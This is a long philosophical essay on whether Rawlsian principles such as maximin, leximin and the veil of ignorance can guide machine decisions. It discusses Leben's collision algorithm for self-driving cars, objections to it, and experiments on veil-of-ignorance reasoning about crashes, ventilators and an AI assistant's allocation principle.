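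Rawls's answer is his first principle, which protects the basic liberties, including the integrity of the person, and takes priority over the difference principle. So the state may not take anybody's eye, however much good it would do. A designer who gives a machine only the difference principle, the part of the theory about the worst off, omits this protection and has to find some other limit on what the machine may do to one person for the sake of another.

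The objection from entitlements is weaker where nobody has produced what is at stake. Nozick thought the difference principle plausible for goods that fall from heaven like manna, if nobody has a special claim to them and the amount that falls depends on how people agree to divide it. He objected that Rawls treated everything as manna, when people make most of what gets distributed. Rawls, however, meant the principle for people who produce things together. The chances of survival in a crash look more like manna than like wages, although they hardly grow if everyone agrees on how to share them. A pedestrian who has the right of way may also think she has a claim.

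Nozick also noticed that the difference principle is what he called organic, meaning that a distribution it counts as just can become unjust when some of the people are left out. This matters for using the principle at different scales. Suppose that three groups have 5, 8 and 20 units of income, and that the only alternative policy would give them 5, 10 and 15. The plain difference principle allows the existing policy, because the bottom group gets 5 under both. If the bottom group is left out, the principle requires the alternative, because the group that is now worst off would have 10 instead of 8.

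Plain maximin therefore gives different results for the same two groups depending on whether the comparison includes someone poorer, even someone the choice does not affect. Applied to the whole population, it would rarely settle a choice between two people on a road, since the worst-off person in the country is almost certainly somewhere else. Leximin avoids this problem because it treats the two 5s as a tie and moves on to the next group, so it favors the alternative whether or not the bottom group is included. So someone who wants one principle for every scale has a reason to choose leximin, though even its result can change if the choice affects the people left out.

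### Whether people and institutions need different principles

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy argued against the division between institutions and persons in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998). He called Rawls's view dualism because it has one set of fundamental principles for institutions and another for individual conduct. Murphy defended monism, on which the same fundamental principles apply to both. In *Responsibility in Theories of Social Justice*, Hibbert describes monism as a continuity of principles from individuals to institutions, and connects it with the idea that justice makes demands whether or not any institutions exist.

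On Rawls's view, individuals have to comply with just institutions and support them, but they don't generally have to reduce inequality themselves. *Institutions and Social Justice* defends this position against both Cohen and Murphy. Murphy asks why people who have a duty to promote just institutions don't also have a duty to promote the aims of those institutions. For example, a rich woman in a country whose government neglects the poor could spend 10,000 dollars on a campaign for a tax law that has no chance of passing, or on school fees for twenty children. A duty to support just institutions seems to favour the campaign, but Murphy thinks she should use whichever means best serves equality.

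Murphy accepts that institutions, rather than individual citizens, should usually do most to reduce inequality, since they can coordinate many people and share the burden among them. He sees this division of labour as a practical arrangement and denies that institutions and individuals fall under different fundamental principles. A monist could therefore tell a doctor to follow an ordinary clinical rule and leave inequality to the tax office, if that arrangement does most for the worst off in the long run. So even if Murphy is right, it doesn't follow that a machine should apply the difference principle case by case. Its designer would have to show that doing so helps the worst off more than a simpler rule would.

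Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, distinguishes the design of institutions from people's conduct and character within them as subjects of morality. In his example from debates about global justice, someone can favour a world state, or hold that global institutions must consider everyone's interests impartially, and still consistently deny that each person must be equally impartial in private life. Dualism is therefore coherent, but this does not answer Murphy, who asks why the two subjects should have different fundamental principles.

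The Rawls scholar Samuel Freeman offers a possible reason. He regards distributive justice as a distinct form of economic justice with social and institutional bases. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the original position, he accepts that people have natural duties and human rights outside any society, but denies that these are enough to work out what members of one society owe each other, because property, contract and exchange depend on shared rules. On this view, the rules determine what counts as somebody's share, so people can't identify fair shares first and then look for the most efficient way to bring them about. Murphy asks what just institutions are for, and on this view they have no purpose that individuals could pursue on their own.

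This reply is persuasive about income, such as the extra pay for Ann's night shifts. It is less persuasive about life and health, because a dose of antibiotic would save A whatever the law of property was. Freeman could say that natural duties, such as the duty of mutual aid, cover such cases, and that the difference principle was never meant to. That would block the move from Rawls's theory of income to a rule for ambulances, but it would leave open what mutual aid requires when a rescuer can save only one of two people.

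### Cohen on personal choices

Cohen argued that the reasons behind the difference principle also apply to choices that the law leaves open. He made the argument in a 1997 article, *Where the Action Is*, which his book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) more or less reprints as a chapter, according to Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009).

The argument starts from incentives. Suppose that engineers work full time when the tax rate is 40 per cent, and the revenue raises the income of the poorest workers to 12,000 dollars. If the engineers worked the same hours at a rate of 60 per cent, the poorest would get 14,000. But they dislike the higher rate and would cut their hours, so the poorest would get 11,000. A government that follows the difference principle will keep the rate at 40 per cent, because 12,000 is the most it can achieve for the poorest.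 Cohen argues that 14,000 is out of reach only because the engineers would choose to work less. An engineer who sincerely believes that inequalities are justified only when the poor need them can't cite her own unwillingness to work at the higher rate as the reason they need this inequality.

Murphy (2012), in a later chapter also called *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, says Cohen wanted to show that Rawls's own account, properly interpreted, tolerates far less inequality than Rawls thought. Cohen believed that Rawls's followers had stopped applying the difference principle too soon, and he was not proposing a rival to it.

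One defence of Rawls appeals to freedom of occupation. Michael Otsuka quotes a passage from *Justice as Fairness* in which Rawls says that people decide for themselves what work to do, and how hard, given the incentives society offers. Rawls presents this as a consequence of the priority of liberty. That priority rules out forcing the engineer to work longer hours, but Cohen can accept this. His claim is about what she ought to do with her freedom, and people often have a legal right to do things they ought not to do.

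A more important defence is that the engineer's choice isn't part of the basic structure. The difference principle applies to the tax law, which she obeys. Cohen responded with a dilemma about where the basic structure ends. If it includes only rules that the state enforces, the boundary is arbitrary, because Rawls singled out the basic structure for its profound effect on people's lives, and unwritten customs, such as daughters doing the housework while sons study, can have effects just as profound. If it includes such customs, it consists partly of what people choose to do within the law, and a principle that applies to it must apply to their choices too. Rawls made the problem worse by sometimes listing the family as part of the basic structure, as Murphy notes.

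The dilemma defeats the view that the basic structure includes only legal institutions, but it doesn't show that every personal choice comes under the difference principle. How one family divides its housework hardly affects the prospects of women as a class, but a custom that millions of families follow does. A defender of Rawls can therefore count widespread practices as part of the basic structure and exclude isolated acts. Cohen could reply that a practice is just many such acts, and that people who see this should each do their part to change the practice. That seems right about what people should do, but on this view an act still matters because of what it contributes to a general pattern.

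Cohen's extension also keeps more of Rawls's theory than a crash algorithm would. His engineer asks how her demands, together with those of other highly paid people, affect the income of the poorest class, rather than comparing two particular people and favouring whichever is worse off. So even if Cohen is right, it takes a further argument to get from the duties of highly paid workers to the rule a car should use at a junction.

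The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives another reason for keeping the difference principle out of personal life. He defends the division of labour as a way of making room for different kinds of value. People care about a fair distribution of income, but also about their friends, their children and their work, and these attachments would not survive if every choice had to benefit the least advantaged. Just institutions let people live by both kinds of value. Cohen accepted part of this argument. Drawing on Scheffler's earlier work, he allowed each person to give some extra weight to her own interests, but he denied that this could justify inequalities as large as those Rawls's followers accept.

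Scheffler's defence does little to exempt a machine's decisions from the difference principle, whatever its merits for human beings. Triage software has no children or career that the principle could crowd out. Its designers and users do have lives of their own, and a car's owner may reasonably object to software that sacrifices her whenever someone else is slightly worse off. But a hospital that applies a maximin rule to strangers leaves everyone free to care about their friends. An objection to such a rule needs other grounds, such as how little the software knows about patients' lives as a whole, or how much one patient may lose for another's small gain. Cohen's argument doesn't address that last problem, because he assumes that the difference principle is correct, which Harsanyi's example of the two patients gives reason to doubt.

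## The proposal to run the original position inside the machine

The philosopher Derek Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, proposed that when a self-driving car cannot avoid hurting somebody, it should do what the people at risk would agree to from an original position. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible manoeuvre. It takes the one that a self-interested person would accept if he didn't know which of those people he was. Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, extended the idea to rescue, medical and military machines and changed one step of the calculation.

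Engineers have told Leben that cars won't need such a rule, because better sensors and backup systems will prevent these situations. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said he would be happy if cars could avoid every collision and make his work unnecessary. But a car that steers around hazards is always comparing possible collisions. If its software treats all obstacles alike, it treats hitting a person as no worse than hitting a bin. He also points out that American drivers have about 30,000 fatal crashes a year, so cars ten times safer would still have about 3,000. Presumably few of these would involve a choice between people.

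### Moral rules as solutions to a cooperation problem

Rawls started from fairness between citizens, but Leben starts from evolution. He thinks moral intuitions evolved because they got self-interested creatures to cooperate, and that moral theories are attempts to make those intuitions consistent. On this view, people should judge a moral theory much as they judge a bridge design, by how well it works.

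His standard test is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two people, Ethan and Sean, each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one of them cheats, he gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each does better by cheating, so two selfish people end up with 1 each when they could have had 2. A moral theory passes the test if it leads them to an outcome better for both than the one selfishness produces.

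Utilitarianism passes here, because 2 + 2 is the largest total. It fails if Sean would get 1,000 instead of 3 by cheating, because maximizing the total would then require Ethan to let Sean cheat him. Maximin passes in both versions, because the highest minimum is 2 in each.

Leben claims that leximin produces cooperation in every game of this kind, but he proves only that leximin never ranks an outcome above one that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The following game is a counterexample to the claim about cooperation. Ethan's payoff is listed first.

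| | Sean cooperates | Sean cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan cooperates | 12, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Ethan cheats | 14, 0 | 10, 2 |

Again each does better by cheating, so Ethan ends up with 10 and Sean with 2, although both would gain by cooperating. But the highest minimum in the table is 4, which requires Ethan to cooperate while Sean cheats. Ethan would then get less than half of what he gets when nobody cooperates, which is the fault Leben found in utilitarianism.

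Maximin gives the right answer again if one measures each person's gain or loss from the outcome in which both cheat. Cooperation then brings gains of 2 and 1, while every other outcome leaves at least one person with a loss or no gain. So the argument from cooperation supports a kind of maximin, provided there is a non-cooperative outcome to measure from, and strangers in the path of a car don't have an obvious one.

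Leben uses the veil of ignorance to produce cooperation. People cheat because their interests diverge, so the veil hides whatever distinguishes one person from another and leaves only the needs everyone shares. Each person then has a selfish reason to care about what happens to everyone.

Leben accepts more of Harsanyi's argument than Rawls did. He agrees that a self-interested party should maximise expected value, but denies that this must lead to utilitarianism. Suppose that six people can either have 10 units each or let one of them have 120 while the rest get nothing. A party with an equal chance of being any of the six expects 10 from the first option and 20 from the second, and would choose the second. Leben's veil also hides how many people get each amount. The party knows that somebody will get nothing, but not whether this means five people or five million, so he can't calculate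 his chances and does best to choose the equal split.

### From survival estimates to a manoeuvre

Danaher (2017), in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars*, imagines a car with one passenger driving down a city street when four pedestrians stumble out from behind a parked car. If the car brakes and keeps straight, it will still hit them, and if it swerves, it will hit a solid wall. The example gives the outcomes as chances of survival.

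| Action | Passenger | Each of four pedestrians | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The algorithm first finds the lowest chance of survival under each action, 0.05 for slowing and 0.01 for swerving. It then selects the action with the higher number. The car therefore slows down and hits the pedestrians, even though more people are likely to die. If the pedestrians' chance were 0.01 and the passenger's 0.05, the car would swerve. A utilitarian car would swerve in both cases.

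When the worst values are equal, the 2017 version of the algorithm masks every instance of the tied value and compares the remaining values, repeating this until one action wins. If no values remain, it picks an action at random. Danaher notes that neither the masking nor the random choice comes from Rawls. However, masking does resemble Rawls's own tie-breaker for social positions.

Leben later decided that masking every tied value was a mistake. Suppose that one action gives three people 1, 2 and 2, and another gives them 1, 1 and 2. The first is better for one person and worse for nobody, but the algorithm masks all the 1s, compares a 2 with a 2, and ranks the actions equally. He had missed this because he had mostly been thinking about two-person cases. In the book he uses leximin, which masks only one instance of the tied value at a time.

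The change matters when the passenger and the four pedestrians are in equal danger. If each would have a 0.01 chance of surviving the collision that involves them, the 2017 version tosses a coin. Leximin sets aside one 0.01 from each side, which leaves three among the pedestrians and none for the passenger, so the car swerves.

For a working car, Leben would replace the survival table with a "risk of harm" to each person on each possible path. The risk depends on the speed and angle of the impact, how well the person is protected, and the person's age and size. If a path carries a risk of 80 for a cyclist and 10 for the car's passenger, a utilitarian car gives the path a score of 90, Leben's car gives it 80, and a car that counts only its passenger's risk gives it 10. Each car then steers away from high-scoring paths on the way to its destination.

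He predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions in total, but that his own might have fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this by simulating millions of encounters. The second prediction is doubtful if one counts deaths, because the sum of the death risks in any encounter is the expected number of deaths, which the utilitarian car minimises.

### Choosing an action instead of a principle

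Rawls's parties choose principles and compare representative positions, whereas Leben's choose an action and compare the people at the scene. The change is deliberate, since Leben says he is using Rawls's theory "for the purpose of individual decision making". He leaves political and economic institutions aside, although he thinks the theory is right about them too.

Part of the proposal conflates things that Rawls kept apart, though it would be unfair to call all of it a misreading. Leben uses "maximin" both for the cautious chooser's rule and for the duty to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. He knows that Rawls came to think the difference principle needed further reasons, but he thinks it follows directly from maximin. This makes him more vulnerable than Rawls to Harsanyi's objections, because Rawls could give up the maximin argument and still defend the difference principle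 for an economy, on grounds that don't apply to a crash.

The parties also divide different goods. Leben counts life, health, opportunity and essential resources as primary goods and leaves out wealth beyond what is essential. He has to include life and health for the theory to cover crashes, although Rawls had left unusual physical needs aside.

A less obvious change is that Leben identifies the worst result by how much each person gains or loses compared with before, whereas Rawls looks at the prospects people end up with. In Leben's example, one person starts with 12 units and another with 34, and a machine has three possible actions.

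| Action | Where they end up | Lowest level | Changes | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 3 | −9 and −30 | −30 |
| Second | 33 and 48 | 33 | +21 and +14 | +14 |
| Third | 28 and 59 | 28 | +16 and +25 | +16 |

He selects the third action. (The book prints the 16 as 14, but the third action wins either way, because leximin would break the resulting tie in its favour.) The second action would leave the poorer person with 33 units instead of 28, so the difference principle, applied to these figures, would favour it. An algorithm named after Rawls can therefore give less to the worse off of two people and more to the better off.

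Leben does this because he thinks it is wrong to make one person's health worse to improve other people's, and comparing only final levels would allow that whenever the person started out healthier. The restriction is a sensible one for machines, but Rawls gets that kind of protection from the equal basic liberties, not from the difference principle.

In the five-person example, everyone starts with about the same chance of survival, so comparing levels and comparing changes give the same answer. The answers differ if the car takes account of age. Leben considers multiplying each person's chance of survival by the years of healthy life they have left, since a party who didn't know his age might want to protect people with more to lose. He thinks the original position could justify this, but he worries about the public reaction and about coming close to ranking people by social value.

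Suppose a car must hit either a woman with 30 years left or a man with 5, and whoever it hits has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. If it hits the woman, she can expect 3 years and he can expect 5. If it hits the man, she can expect 30 years and he can expect half a year. Maximin over levels protects the man, because half a year is the lowest of the four expectations, so the weighting has the opposite effect from the one intended. Maximin over changes protects the woman, who would lose 27 years to his four and a half. This second version minimises the largest individual loss, which may be what people want from a car but is different from helping whoever is worst off.

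The proposal also treats Rawls's theory as a complete guide to right action, which Rawls later said it was not. Claudia Brändle and Schmidt draw on his later work. They want answers to questions about self-driving cars that every reasonable citizen could accept, whatever their moral doctrine. Someone who rejects Leben's account of what morality evolved for could hardly be expected to accept a car's behaviour that is justified by that account.

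Leben could drop the appeal to Rawls and rely on the argument from cooperation alone, since he regards the original position as a tool for producing cooperation. But crashes are not cooperation problems, and Leben describes moral dilemmas as non-cooperative cases to which the theory must extend. In the five-person example, neither action is better for everyone, so mutual benefit gives no reason to choose one over the other. Someone who followed maximin whenever cooperation was possible and saved the greatest number in crashes would do as well on the Prisoner's Dilemma as someone who always followed maximin. Leben's best answer is that one consistent rule is preferable to two. This is some reason to use maximin in crashes too, but a much weaker one than if the two-part rule failed to produce cooperation.

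Leben does the original-position reasoning beforehand and concludes that the parties would accept leximin. The car itself only does the arithmetic that leximin requires. Leben has the parties consider one collision at a time, but they might choose differently if they were choosing a rule to be installed in every car on the road.

### Helmets

One complaint is that maximin penalises people for being careful. If a car following maximin must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Jesse Kirkpatrick objected in *Slate* that this is unfair and might discourage riders from wearing helmets.

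Leben calls the worry about incentives silly because a rider is far more likely to have an ordinary accident, in which a helmet helps, than to be one of two people a car must choose between. That seems right as long as such choices are as rare as he expects.

His answer about fairness is less convincing. He says that the software does not aim to hit or punish anyone, and that if leximin is the best procedure from the original position, its result is fair by definition. A rider who complains about the helmet rule is questioning whether the parties would agree to leximin, so it doesn't help to tell her that whatever they agree to is fair. She can also accept that nobody intends to punish her and still object that her precautions expose her to more risk.

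### Keeling's objections

Geoff Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues against Leben's answer. One of his objections, which he credits to Richard Pettigrew, is that the numbers in the table are probabilities of survival, and it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is a primary good, even though survival is. Leben's parties therefore choose between gambles on a primary good, whereas Rawls's parties compare shares of the goods themselves.

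This is a problem for using maximin. A thoroughly cautious party would look at the worst possible outcome, which is death whether the car slows or swerves, so maximin would not favor either. Leben gets a definite answer by counting likelihoods when he works out how badly off each person is, but he excludes them when the party wonders which person he will be. One could defend this by saying that a risk to one person is a fact about that person, while averaging over different people ignores the differences between them, but that is a moral claim about persons that doesn't follow from self-interest behind a veil.

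Keeling also uses the Archimedean property, an axiom of expected utility theory. If somebody prefers A to B and B to C, the axiom requires that a gamble between A and C with a high enough chance of A is better than B. Maximin violates the axiom for the same reason that it forbids the flight in Harsanyi's Chicago example.

A crash can have the same structure. Suppose one action gives one person a 0.01 chance of survival and 999 others a 0.99 chance, while the other gives all thousand a 0.05 chance. Under Leben's rule, the car takes the second action. A party who knew these numbers and thought himself equally likely to be anyone would surely choose the first. Leben can reply that the axiom concerns gambles with known chances, and that his parties don't know their chances of being in each position because the veil hides how many people are in it.

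That reply is hard to combine with leximin. To break ties by masking one value at a time, the parties have to know how many people share the lowest value, which the veil was supposed to hide. Leben acknowledges that this makes numbers relevant again but says they matter only between equal losses, because the equal suffering of many people is worse than that of one. Many people would agree, but parties who may count people to settle a tie can also use the count to work out their chances, and then the argument against Harsanyi no longer works.

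Keeling had pointed out that leximin, given complete information about survival probabilities, saves the greater number when one person faces many, rather than tossing a coin. Leben's book meets this point by adopting leximin in full, but the car's choice can then depend on whether survival chances are exactly equal. If the passenger would have a 0.010 chance of surviving a swerve, and each of the four pedestrians the same chance of surviving being hit, the car swerves and saves the four. If the pedestrians' chance were 0.011, it would drive into them, and it is hard to see how crash records could support estimates that precise.

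## The veil as a test of impartiality in single choices

Most objections to Leben's algorithm concern the rule his parties adopt, not the veil of ignorance itself. Someone who rejects leximin can still ask, before making a particular decision, what she would want if she did not know which of the affected people she was. Used this way, the veil is a check for bias that requires neither the maximin rule nor a theory of society.

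Suppose a ward has one free bed, and the manager on duty, who is 68, thinks it should go to the older of two patients. If he changes his mind when he imagines that he could be either patient, his own age probably influenced his first answer. If he still favours the older patient, he has some reason to think his age didn't bias him, but he may be wrong about how ill each patient is.

A hospital can also actually withhold the information. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* uses the veil as inspiration for withholding biasing information from people, institutions and machines. A manager who never learns the patients' names will find it harder to favour a neighbour.

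### Harsanyi's account of moral judgement

A rich man might say that he prefers capitalism because under socialism he would be a minor official at best. Harsanyi calls this a personal preference. The man makes a moral judgement only if he seriously tries to disregard what he knows about his own position and chooses as if he were equally likely to be in anyone's place.

Harsanyi framed this definition for social systems and practices, but the arithmetic works just as well for a single act. If an action leaves k out of n people alive, someone with an equal chance of being any of them survives with probability k/n. So if he cares only about surviving, the equal-chance rule always favours the action that leaves more people alive.

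Rawls objected that the figure 1/n rests on no evidence. The objection is weaker for a single choice, where the chooser often knows exactly how many people are affected. Harsanyi also interprets 1/n as the moral principle that everyone's interests get the same weight, which needs no such evidence. That answers Rawls, but not someone who doubts that gains and losses to different people should be added up. Maximin also ignores who each person is, but it does so without adding up gains and losses.

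The chooser has to take on other people's tastes as well as their circumstances. In Harsanyi's example, anyone judging whether a student dormitory should serve a lot of fish has to consider whether the students like fish, whatever his own taste. Likewise, a man who would hate to live on a ventilator can't assume that a patient would hate it too. The veil doesn't help with this, since you can forget who you are and still not know what another person's life is like.

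### A footbridge and a self-driving car

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested what happens when people try the exercise. They ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Relatively few people approve of pushing him.

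Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, and reported what they would want for purely selfish reasons. Their chance of living would be 5 in 6 if someone pushed the man and 1 in 6 otherwise. They then read the ordinary version of the dilemma and gave their moral judgement. They approved of pushing more often than a control group that read the ordinary version without doing the veil exercise first.

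The experiment compared the groups only on the moral judgement they made afterwards. The selfish answer behind the veil is hardly in doubt, and the experiment tested whether giving that answer would influence people's later judgement of what is right. It had this effect in a medical dilemma as well, in a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and in a policy question about self-driving cars.

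*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), a later paper, describes one of the car experiments, which had 735 participants. A car can swerve into a wall, which kills its passenger, or keep going, which kills nine pedestrians. The veil group imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian, and reported what they would want the car to do. The control group did the same exercise with the odds reversed. Both groups then judged whether it is morally acceptable to program a car to minimise deaths, and the veil group gave more utilitarian answers.

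The researchers reversed the odds so that the control group would do the same kind of calculation and imagine the same people. Only the veil group had odds that treated all ten people equally. But a selfish person in the control group should want the car to keep going, since that gives him a 9 in 10 chance of living. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the control exercise pushing people away from the utilitarian answer. The footbridge experiment avoids this problem because its control group did no exercise, but practice with survival odds alone might have changed the veil group's answers. The two designs together are more convincing than either alone.

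"Equal chances" can mean an equal chance of being each person or an equal chance of being in each role, and a selfish person has a reason to care how many people die only in the first case. The odds in the 2019 experiments were uneven, whereas Martin et al. show participants a crash from both the passenger's and the pedestrian's perspective, which gives them even odds of being in either role. At those odds a selfish person has no reason to prefer one manoeuvre, because each gives him a one in two chance of living, however many pedestrians there are. Their participants still preferred utilitarian cars, so they must have cared about the number of deaths for some other reason.

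*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023) reports two studies of self-driving cars that used two versions of the veil and lifted it in stages by disclosing personal information to participants. Since there are several ways to set up a veil, anyone who uses one to check a decision would do well to try more than one version.

### The last ventilator

During the first peak of the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, Huang and colleagues asked Americans about a doctor with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, and staff were already preparing him for it. A 25-year-old arrived moments later. The ventilator would work equally well for either, and whoever got it would live to 80. Participants learned that some ethicists prefer "first come, first served" because it doesn't discriminate by age, and that a utilitarian would choose to save the most years of life.

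The veil group first imagined having a 50 per cent chance of being each patient. If the doctor treats the older patient, they have an even chance of living another 15 years or dying at 25, which gives them an expected 7.5 more years of life. If the doctor treats the younger patient, they have an even chance of living another 55 years or dying at 65, which gives them an expected 27.5 more years.

In the first study, of 414 people, 66 per cent of the veil group then judged it morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53 per cent of the control group, which had done no reasoning exercise. In a replication with 1,256 people, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent. The average shift was modest, but the replication had enough older participants to show that the shift differed greatly by age.

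| Participant's age | Approved without the exercise | Approved after the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the exercise eliminated self-serving bias among the older participants. The moral judgements in the table fit that conclusion, but only 37 people over 60 were in the veil group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 76 per cent. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed a comprehension check, about 45 per cent of the veil group and 13 per cent of the control group. The veil group's rate was higher partly because it had two checks. With everyone included, the figure for over-60s still rose from 33 to 55 per cent.

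The answers people gave behind the veil suggest that some bias remained. Everyone imagined the same even odds, but 83 per cent of the youngest group wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, compared with 62 per cent of the oldest group. Perhaps people over 60 value another 15 years more highly, or find it harder to imagine being 25. Real people who reason behind the veil still know their own age, unlike the parties in Rawls's original position.

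### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, had people choose a principle instead of judging an act. In five studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group of four that harvested trees, and earned a bonus for each tree. The four fields ranged from sparse to dense. Each participant chose how an AI assistant would add to some of the harvests. It could help the players with the worst fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. People in the veil group chose before they learned which field was theirs.

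In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were about nine times as high behind the veil as among people who knew their field. In the next three studies, they were between two and five times as high. One of these was a live computer game. In another, participants knew that the rest of their group were bots, so they had nobody else to be fair to. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the written descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", alongside charts of the results, and found no significant effect. Part of the effect seems to depend on people reading words like "most disadvantaged".

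After the harvest, participants received a new field at random and reported whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst off would now lose by that choice. Of these, 66 per cent in the veil group kept it, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field from the start. Among participants who had chosen the largest total, only about 30 per cent in either group kept their choice when it no longer benefited them.

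The table compares what each exercise hid.

| Experiment | What participants did not know | Odds | What they chose behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car (2019) | Whether they were the passenger or one of nine pedestrians | Stated: 1 in 10 and 9 in 10 | What one car should do |
| Ventilator (2021) | Whether they were the older or the younger patient | Stated: even | Which patient a doctor should treat |
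| AI assistant (2023) | Which of four fields they would have | Random assignment, which implies 1 in 4 | A principle for the assistant |

In each case, participants knew almost everything else, including what would happen under each option. Rawls's parties know far less and are given no odds. The car and ventilator exercises, with their stated odds, are much closer to Harsanyi's thought experiment than to Rawls's, although the researchers cite Rawls as their main inspiration.

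### Whether the experiments conflict

The papers on the car and ventilator experiments conclude that the veil makes people more utilitarian, while Weidinger and colleagues conclude that it makes them favour the worst off. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because utilitarianism and leximin recommend the same action in the footbridge, car and ventilator cases. If the doctor treats the 25-year-old, the shorter of the two lives lasts 65 years, but if he treats the 65-year-old, the shorter life lasts only 25. Even plain maximin therefore favours the younger patient. In the other two cases somebody dies whichever option is chosen, so the worst outcomes are tied, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of the larger group. A participant who approved of saving the nine pedestrians could have been following either theory.

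Only the harvest game separates the two principles. A party who wanted the largest expected bonus would have told the assistant to collect as many trees as possible, yet most people behind the veil chose to help the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness explains this better than fear of getting a bad field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness in explaining their choice accounted for about 51 per cent of the variation in choices, by one standard measure, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But people wrote these explanations after choosing, and anyone who had just helped the worst off would naturally call that fair. The small stakes are better evidence that fairness mattered more, because the harvest bonus was at most £1.50 and few people need insurance against losing that.

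Small stakes also make it easier to be generous, and the assistant in the harvest game only added trees to someone's harvest. In a crash, protecting one person can mean killing another. The harvest game is therefore weak evidence that people would want a car to follow maximin. The car experiment can't distinguish principles related to maximin from utilitarianism.

In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings also support consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. The experiments show that people who have just imagined having an equal chance of being each person affected are more willing to approve of saving the larger number. This supports a claim about what is right only if imagining equal chances is the correct way to be impartial, which critics of consequentialism deny. The footbridge exercise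 covers only each person's chance of living, so participants cannot say that pushing a man to his death is worse than failing to save somebody. They may well approve of pushing afterwards because the exercise left out their reason against it.

Huang and colleagues write in the ventilator paper that their findings can't give definite answers to the moral questions, and Weidinger and colleagues say much the same about principles for AI. The results also neither confirm nor refute Rawls's argument, which concerns what parties with very little information have reason to choose for a whole society.

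### Scanlon's test without a veil

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a contract theory of individual conduct in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. His theory has no veil, and people know who they are. But they are looking for principles that others with the same aim could also accept, so they can't reasonably insist on whatever suits them. To test a principle, one compares the objections that a person in each position could raise, one by one, without adding them up.

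In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks the station should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable.

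The equal-chance rule gives the opposite answer if the audience is large enough. Suppose the hour lowers Jones's well-being by 1,000 units and the interruption lowers each viewer's by a hundredth of a unit. Someone with an equal chance of being Jones or any of the viewers would rather leave him there once more than 100,000 people are watching. In an earlier essay, *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), Scanlon distrusted this kind of reasoning because a gamble may be sensible for someone who doesn't yet know who she will be, even though the person who loses by it could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Jones could ask why he should bear this pain for other people's entertainment, and the veil replaces that question with one about whether the odds are good.

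Scanlon's test and the equal-chance veil often agree. Each of the nine pedestrians has as strong an objection to dying as the passenger has, and Scanlon allows the number of people to be decisive in such a case, since otherwise the additional people would make no difference. The two can differ in the footbridge case, where the man can object to being used as well as to being killed. In the ventilator case, the younger patient would lose 55 years and the older one 15, so the younger patient has a strong objection to "first come, first served". The older patient can reply that staff had already begun to prepare him.

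Unlike the bias check, Scanlon's test shows a designer which person has the strongest complaint and what it is about. It is harder to apply, though, because people disagree about what is reasonable, including whether an objection should rest on the risk someone faced beforehand or on the harm she suffered. The test judges acts, but it does so through principles for everyone's behaviour, so someone who wants to know whether a car was wrong to swerve has to ask which general principle would have allowed it.

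### The veil in guidance for Claude

In January 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and judgement it wants its Claude models to have. In a discussion of how to treat people fairly when their values differ greatly, the constitution lists ideals that can help, including veils of ignorance, the golden rule, and asking what policies one would want a wider class of agents to follow.

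This is much closer to the ward manager's check than to Leben's algorithm, because it uses the veil as one of several aids to judgement, without maximin. For example, if a user asks Claude whether a new voting law is fair, it could consider whether it would give the same answer without knowing which party the law helps.

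## Whether a crash meets Rawls's conditions for maximin

Rawls called maximin an "unusual rule" and thought it made sense only in special circumstances. He took three conditions for using it from the economist William Fellner's *Probability and Profit* (1965). First, the chooser cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or can estimate this only very insecurely. Second, the chooser cares little or nothing about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees. Third, the rejected options could lead to results that the chooser can hardly accept. These conditions reinforce one another, and the case for maximin is clearest when a choice meets all three to the highest degree.

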